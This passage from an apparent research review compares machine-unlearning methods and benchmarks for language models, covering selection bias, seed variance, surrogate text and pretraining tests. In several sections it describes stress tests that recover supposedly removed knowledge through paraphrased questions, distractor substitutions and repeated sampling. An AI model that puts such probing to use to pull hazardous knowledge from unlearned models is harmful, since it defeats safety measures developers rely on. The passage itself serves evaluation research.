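GradDiff ranks last partly because of how Dorna and colleagues chose its settings. For each method, they picked the model with the highest harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, and only then measured privacy. This favors over-unlearning as long as the model stays useful. A milder GradDiff model might have ranked much higher, but it would not have been selected during tuning.

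Dorna and colleagues left privacy out because real developers usually lack the retain model and unseen text that the privacy scores need. A developer who already had a retain model could use it instead of unlearning. They think it's fair to tune on the forget set, because the aim is to erase exactly that data. They leave open which ranking and selection procedure is best.

The tuning also makes SimNPO's win less impressive. The procedure rewarded more forgetting, yet the best SimNPO model had a forgetting score of only 0.32, so no other setting could have produced much more forgetting without a large loss of utility. Nobody tuned SimNPO to match the retain model's score of 0.31. It came close because of the limits of the settings tried.

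### A different order from the same eight methods

Lee, Kim and Jo ranked the same methods on the same task and model size, but included privacy when choosing the settings. AltPO rose to first place with 0.784, followed by NPO (0.752), SimNPO (0.733), IdkDPO (0.720), GradDiff (0.686) and RMU (0.631). UNDIAL fell to seventh with 0.088, and IdkNLL scored zero.

GradDiff's rise from 0.009 to 0.686 is the kind of change the new selection rule should produce. GradDiff gained much better privacy, with a new score of 0.789, in exchange for a lower average of forgetting and utility. The published scores imply that the harmonic mean of those two fell from 0.87 to about 0.64.

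But selection can't explain the whole change. If both teams had trained the same models and scored them the same way, choosing models by the final score could only have raised each method's result, but UNDIAL's fell from 0.42 to 0.09. SimNPO's change is just as hard to explain, because its new model averages about 0.70 on forgetting and utility, whereas Dorna and colleagues found nothing better than 0.49 when they tuned for that average.

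The two teams tried different settings. Lee, Kim and Jo lowered UNDIAL's correct-token scores by 10 in every run, while Dorna and colleagues tried 3, 10 and 30. Lee, Kim and Jo also varied the length of training and used different layers for RMU. They calculated forgetting and utility scores the same way as OpenUnlearning, but they may have calculated privacy scores differently. In their tests, IdkNLL scored about zero on every attack at every setting, compared with 0.17 in the original ranking.

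They then added UDS to the privacy score, and SimNPO overtook NPO by 0.722 to 0.710. The NPO model did better on the MIAs but had more recoverable knowledge, with a UDS of 0.619 against 0.739 for SimNPO. However, they had selected both models before adding UDS. When they repeated the selection with UDS included, the new NPO model had a higher learning rate and its UDS was 0.199 higher. The change in ranking might therefore disappear if they reselected the models for every method this way.

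### Random seeds and shared settings

Even with fixed settings, a method's score depends on the target model it starts from. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. Researchers often repeat the unlearning with several seeds but start from the same target model each time. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, explain why this isn't enough. If they train I target models and run unlearning J times on each, the variance of the average score is:

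variance = (V_train + V_unlearn / J) / I

V_train is the variance from training the target model, and V_unlearn is the variance from unlearning. Repeating unlearning on the same target model reduces only the contribution from V_unlearn. For example, if V_train is 4 and V_unlearn is 1, averaging ten unlearning runs on one target model gives a variance of 4.1, while averaging one run on each of ten target models gives 0.5.

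Lanyon and colleagues used OpenUnlearning to test this on forget01, the TOFU task with two authors to forget. They trained five Llama 3.2 1B target models that differed only in their seeds. For some methods, including plain gradient ascent (GradDiff without the retain part), the results covered nearly the full range of both utility and *forget quality*. Forget quality is a p-value from a test of whether the unlearned and retain models have similar Truth Ratios. P-values can vary a lot by chance even when two models behave alike, so the spread in forget quality is less surprising than the spread in utility.

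Five seeds on TOFU's smallest task can't show how much the forget10 ranking would change. But Dorna and colleagues report one score per method, without error bars, so SimNPO's lead of 0.01 over RMU is too small to establish that it is better. Training another target model took Lanyon and colleagues only about ten minutes, so it would be practical to repeat the comparison with several target models.

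A comparison can also be unfair when every method uses the same settings. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared RMU with KL Min on the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B. KL Min trains in reverse on the forget set while keeping the model's retain-set predictions close to the original ones. RMU won clearly at a learning rate of 0.00001, where KL Min had almost no effect, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005.

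When Chew and colleagues tuned each method separately, the simple methods did best. GADiff, which works like GradDiff, came first of nine on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL-8B. But both the tuning and the ranking used retain-set performance minus forget-set performance, which again rewards over-unlearning. On text-only multiple-choice questions about the forget set, GADiff's LLaVA model scored 0%, which is worse than guessing. Its win looks much like GradDiff's win in the OpenUnlearning ranking that leaves out privacy.

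### Comparing whole trade-off curves

*Forget What Comes Next* avoids choosing a single model per method by plotting forgetting against utility for about 2,400 settings, covering seven methods and eight benchmarks. It draws a curve through each method's best trade-offs, so readers can see how much utility each method loses at a given level of forgetting. The runs took about 2,000 hours on H100 graphics processors.

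The paper summarizes each curve by the area under it, which is 1 if the method reaches the forgetting target without losing utility. On TOFU and MUSE, the target is the retain model's result, so the goal is to match that model rather than forget as much as possible. The paper's own method, PINT, trains the model so that its hidden states reveal less about the next forget-set token. PINT's average area is 0.95, and no other method exceeds 0.90.

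Scholten and colleagues also compared trade-offs, with 100 settings per method and five seeds for most models, and their own method did best too. It repeatedly trains the model on its own answers, favoring those that share few words with its original answer. They also measured forgetting by word overlap, which gives their method an advantage. *Forget What Comes Next* didn't test their method.

These curves leave out privacy and still depend on the chosen metrics. On MUSE's news articles, every method in *Forget What Comes Next* reduced the model's utility by at least a third before the model answered factual questions as poorly as the retain model. When tested on reproducing the articles word for word, the model unlearned with PINT matched the retain model and kept 91% of its original utility.

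## Do these benchmarks show that knowledge is gone?

All of these comparisons assume that a benchmark's questions are a fair sample of what people will ask. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested this assumption by making small, harmless changes to the questions, using no jailbreaks and staying within each benchmark's subject. Some models that had done well on the original tests then gave answers containing facts they were meant to unlearn, and others lost abilities they should have kept.

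### Small changes to the questions

On TOFU, Thaker and colleagues asked in one prompt about Nikolai Abilov, an author the models had to forget, and Adwoa Ampomah, one they had to remember. The retain model made up an answer about Abilov and named Ampomah correctly, as it should. A model unlearned with TOFU's preference-optimization method (IdkDPO in OpenUnlearning) refused the whole prompt, although it could answer the question about Ampomah on its own. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about the forget set, didn't flag the prompt, and its model named both authors. Gradient ascent handled combined questions best, with retain-set scores that hardly changed, though they were lower to begin with.

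For WMDP, the researchers took the general-knowledge questions that test what a model has retained and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget data. This shouldn't make a question harder, and the original model's accuracy mostly rose. After unlearning with RMU, the same change lowered accuracy by 28%, to near chance, an effect the standard test had missed.

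They also wrote a filter that removes nothing from the model. It searches each TOFU question and answer for the name of a forgotten author and prints a refusal if it finds one. On forget10, it blocked 399 of the 400 forget-set answers and let every retain-set answer through. The question-answer pair it missed gave only the author's last name. ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on an even weaker clue, the word "college". The test software puts a line naming the topic before each question, and "college" appears in that line only for general-knowledge questions. Without the line, the classifier did worse than guessing.

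An output filter is less likely to earn a good score on OpenUnlearning, because most of its metrics use the model's token probabilities, which the filter doesn't change. But IdkDPO and RMU change the weights, and they failed too. Dorna and colleagues accept the criticism. In their limitations section, they cite the description of these benchmarks as weak measures of progress and agree that the division into forget and retain sets needs more scrutiny. They also plan to add tests like the paired questions. These would close the gaps Thaker and colleagues found, though a method could pass the new questions and still fail on other wording.

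### Text related to the forget set

A model might also forget the exact text in the forget set but keep what it learned from that text. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) argue, for example, that a model that has forgotten a novel should also get worse at predicting fan fiction based on it.

Most forget sets have no fan fiction, so Jia and colleagues generate a *surrogate set*, which is related in meaning to the forget set but worded differently:

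1. They finetune a copy of the target model on the forget set again.
2. The target model continues a sentence from the forget set, and the program rewrites the result several times. The rewriting favors words that the finetuned copy finds likely. It also moves the sentence's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, away from the embeddings of the forget set.
3. They keep a sentence only if it is fluent, its embedding is far from the forget set, and the finetuning made it clearly more likely.

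The last condition is meant to show that the sentence contains something the model can learn from the forget set. About 100 sentences are enough, because the aim is to find counterexamples to a metric rather than to cover a whole book.

Jia and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B on three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic online comments and WMDP's biology material. They unlearned each set with NPO and with RMU, then applied seven metrics, including three membership inference attacks, a relearning test and logit lens. This gave 126 comparisons between a forget set and its surrogate. In 77 of them (61.1%), the average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation. The difference was this large in 38 of the 42 comparisons for the novel, 22 of 42 for WMDP and 17 of 42 for the toxic comments. The surrogate usually looked less forgotten than the forget set, but in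 nine of the 77 it looked more forgotten, mostly when measured with ZLib.

These results show that a good score on the forget set often doesn't extend to related text, but they don't prove that knowledge of the novel survived. Jia and colleagues had also finetuned the models on 11 other fantasy novels and on fan fiction, none of which was in the forget set. A retain model trained on all of that might predict the surrogate sentences just as well. They left out metrics that need a retain model, so they can't rule this out. They also selected sentences for their distance from the forget set, and the differences shrank when they required less distance.

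Jia and colleagues argue that a metric for copyright or safety should report the worst result across the forget set and related text, even if the unlearning method is at fault rather than the metric. That standard would be too strict for a request to delete particular records.

### Knowledge from pretraining

TOFU and MUSE add the unwanted knowledge by finetuning, just before unlearning starts. A real model is more likely to have learned it during pretraining, among billions or trillions of other tokens. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built the models in *HUBBLE* to study this case. They pretrained each model twice, once on ordinary web text (the standard model) and once on the same text with extra passages inserted (the perturbed model). The insertions included book passages, invented biographies and test questions, and each appeared a random number of times, from 0 to 256. They made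 up only 0.016% of the larger, 500-billion-token corpus.

The final 1B model had not memorized the passages when they were inserted only in the first quarter of pretraining, but inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them throughout. Finetuning comes even later, so a model finetuned on TOFU may retain the facts in it unusually well.

Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on an 8B perturbed model by trying to make it forget half of the texts it had seen 256 times and keep the other half. Ideally, it would end up like the standard model on the first half and like the original perturbed model on everything else. They tried RMU, SatImp and representation rerouting, which alters hidden states as RMU does, with a range of settings for each. SatImp came closest to the target, but none of the methods reached it. All three reduced the model's memory of the forget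 set, but they also damaged its memory of the texts it was supposed to keep. The general pattern was the same when the retain set was the other half of the texts instead of Wikipedia text.

The test shows that removing one biography without harming similar ones is difficult, even when the researchers know exactly what the model was trained on. But it covered only three methods and left out SimNPO, which lost no utility on TOFU, so it doesn't show that every method fails on knowledge from pretraining.

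The best defense of TOFU is that researchers need this kind of control. Nobody knows how many web pages repeat a real person's data, and nobody can afford to train the retain model for it. Despite their criticism, Thaker and colleagues recommend more work on unlearning finetuned data, because retraining is possible there and provides an accurate baseline. The Hubble models offer the same control in a more realistic setting, but the project used about 200,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, whereas a TOFU target model takes minutes to train.

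Even Hubble's unlearning test uses heavily repeated text. Wei and colleagues ran OpenUnlearning's membership inference attacks on the 8B model. The attacks almost perfectly identified book passages that the model had seen 256 times, but for passages seen once, the AUC was only 0.53 to 0.55, barely better than chance. Even before unlearning, an auditor using these attacks could hardly tell that such a passage had been in the training data.

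### Is the retain model the right goal?

The retain model became the ideal because of privacy law. In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) describe early work toward a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted data. This goal suits a deletion request like Carmen Montenegro's, where the model should show no sign of having seen the data.

A developer might instead want to remove knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. If the forget set contains papers on the subject, but textbooks elsewhere in the training data explain some of the same things, a retain model trained without the papers could still answer the dangerous questions. An unlearned model that matched this retain model perfectly would meet TOFU's standard, even though it could still provide knowledge the developer wanted to remove.

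Jia and colleagues call these two aims data-level and knowledge-level unlearning. Thaker and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the first and call the second "censorship" or "alignment". The second aim needs different tests, because the knowledge has to be unavailable however someone asks for it, and hard to restore. OpenUnlearning's relearning test compares an unlearned model with a retain model, but a retain model might also learn dangerous material quickly. A developer would need to know how much data and computation an attacker needs to restore the knowledge.

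Over-unlearning also matters less for hazardous knowledge, because a model's obvious ignorance of it doesn't reveal anyone's personal data. It is still a problem if people can infer the correct answer from the answers the model avoids, or if the model also loses ordinary biology knowledge. OpenUnlearning's privacy score penalizes any difference from the retain model, so it is reasonable for a deletion request but would be the wrong test for WMDP.

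OpenUnlearning supports WMDP, but Dorna and colleagues ran both their meta-evaluation and their comparison of methods on TOFU, with a 1B model. They say the findings need to be extended to other settings. A safety team therefore can't tell from these experiments whether Extraction Strength is a good measure of hazardous knowledge, or whether SimNPO would remove such knowledge.

There is some evidence that rankings from TOFU don't carry over to knowledge from pretraining. *Learning What to Forget* compares methods on TOFU, with Llama-3.1-8B, and on RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, with Phi-3-Mini. Its main score is the percentage reduction in forget-set knowledge minus the percentage loss on the retain set, with a minimum of 0:

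| Method | TOFU | RWKU |
|---|---:|---:|
| SimNPO | 62.8 | 22.1 |
| DPO | 44.5 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 8.5 |
| GradDiff | 22.4 | 45.2 |

GradDiff ranks last of these four methods on TOFU and first on RWKU, although on RWKU it lost more than a third of the retain-set knowledge. The two tests used different models, and each result comes from a single run, so the source of the knowledge may not be the only reason for the reversal. RWKU doesn't test hazardous knowledge either.

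### Asking more than once

Many unlearning tests check only one answer per question, generated with *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely next token. Chatbots usually choose among likely tokens at random, so a user who repeats a question gets different answers. If each answer has a 1% chance of revealing a fact, the chance that at least one of 128 answers reveals it is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or 72%.

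Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this effect. Their metric is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

Here S is the score of one answer. On TOFU, S is 1 if a separate language model finds that the answer implies the correct one, and 0 otherwise. Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 200 answers to each question and used them to estimate leak@k for values of k up to 128. These are some of their results for a 1B Llama model that could choose any token, with its probabilities unaltered:

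| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Target model | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Retain model | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. But the score of the retain model, which never saw the facts, also rises, from 0.169 to 0.622. With 128 tries, it will often guess an author's genre correctly. One of their examples from MUSE asks for the new number of a bus route numbered 666. The retain model gave the correct answer, 669, in one of its 64 attempts.

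The difference from the retain model's score is a better measure of remaining knowledge. At 128 answers, this is 0.21 for GradDiff and 0.12 for NPO, so both models still have some of the knowledge, but much less than their raw scores suggest. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, scores below the retain model throughout. RULE, the paper's own method, samples answers during training and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. Its score of 0.041 is excellent if the aim is to keep a fact from ever appearing, but for a deletion request it looks like over-unlearning, because a model never trained on data about the author would guess correctly far more often.

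Guessing is an even bigger problem with multiple-choice questions. A model that picks at random from four options has a 90% chance of choosing the right one at least once in eight tries. For WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues also asked for free-form answers and had a language model judge them, because a model can choose the wrong option and still reveal hazardous knowledge in its explanation. The model unlearned with RMU revealed almost nothing when they kept the sampling close to greedy decoding, but when they made the sampling more random, it revealed more with each extra attempt. The one unlearned with NPO revealed nothing because it wrote gibberish.

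Some of OpenUnlearning's metrics, such as Probability and Truth Ratio, measure more than the model's top answer, but they cover only a few fixed wordings. Sampling can turn up the fact in any wording, but it takes much longer. With 200 answers to each of forget10's 400 questions, an evaluator has to generate and score 80,000 answers per model.

Rewording a question can also bring out knowledge that a single prompt misses. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland in which simple paraphrasing raised some unlearned models' scores tenfold. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) proposes a worst-case score, which counts a fact as known if the model answers any of several paraphrases correctly. The paper applies the same rule to prompts that include material from the retain set.

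*Learning What to Forget* uses this approach, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, and shows that Extraction Strength can miss a large difference between two methods. The paper compares its own method, ATWU, with FUNDIAL, a version of UNDIAL that targets nouns. Both reduced Extraction Strength on the forget set from 0.706 to below 0.05, but ATWU cut the worst-case score by 84% and FUNDIAL by only 41%.

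A worst-case test also needs a check on general quality. JensUn, the method from *Unlearning That Lasts*, cut the worst-case score on TOFU by 98% with the 8B model, more than any other method. But the unlearned model's answers were very repetitive and won only 11% of comparisons with the original model's answers.

The gap between ATWU and FUNDIAL may partly reflect how the researchers tuned the methods. On TOFU, they chose each method's settings based on the difference in Extraction Strength between the retain and forget sets. This favors models that do well on Extraction Strength, including any that suppress the original wording but leave the fact accessible through a paraphrase. Dorna and colleagues didn't test for this in their meta-evaluation, because they didn't tune their unlearned models separately against each metric.
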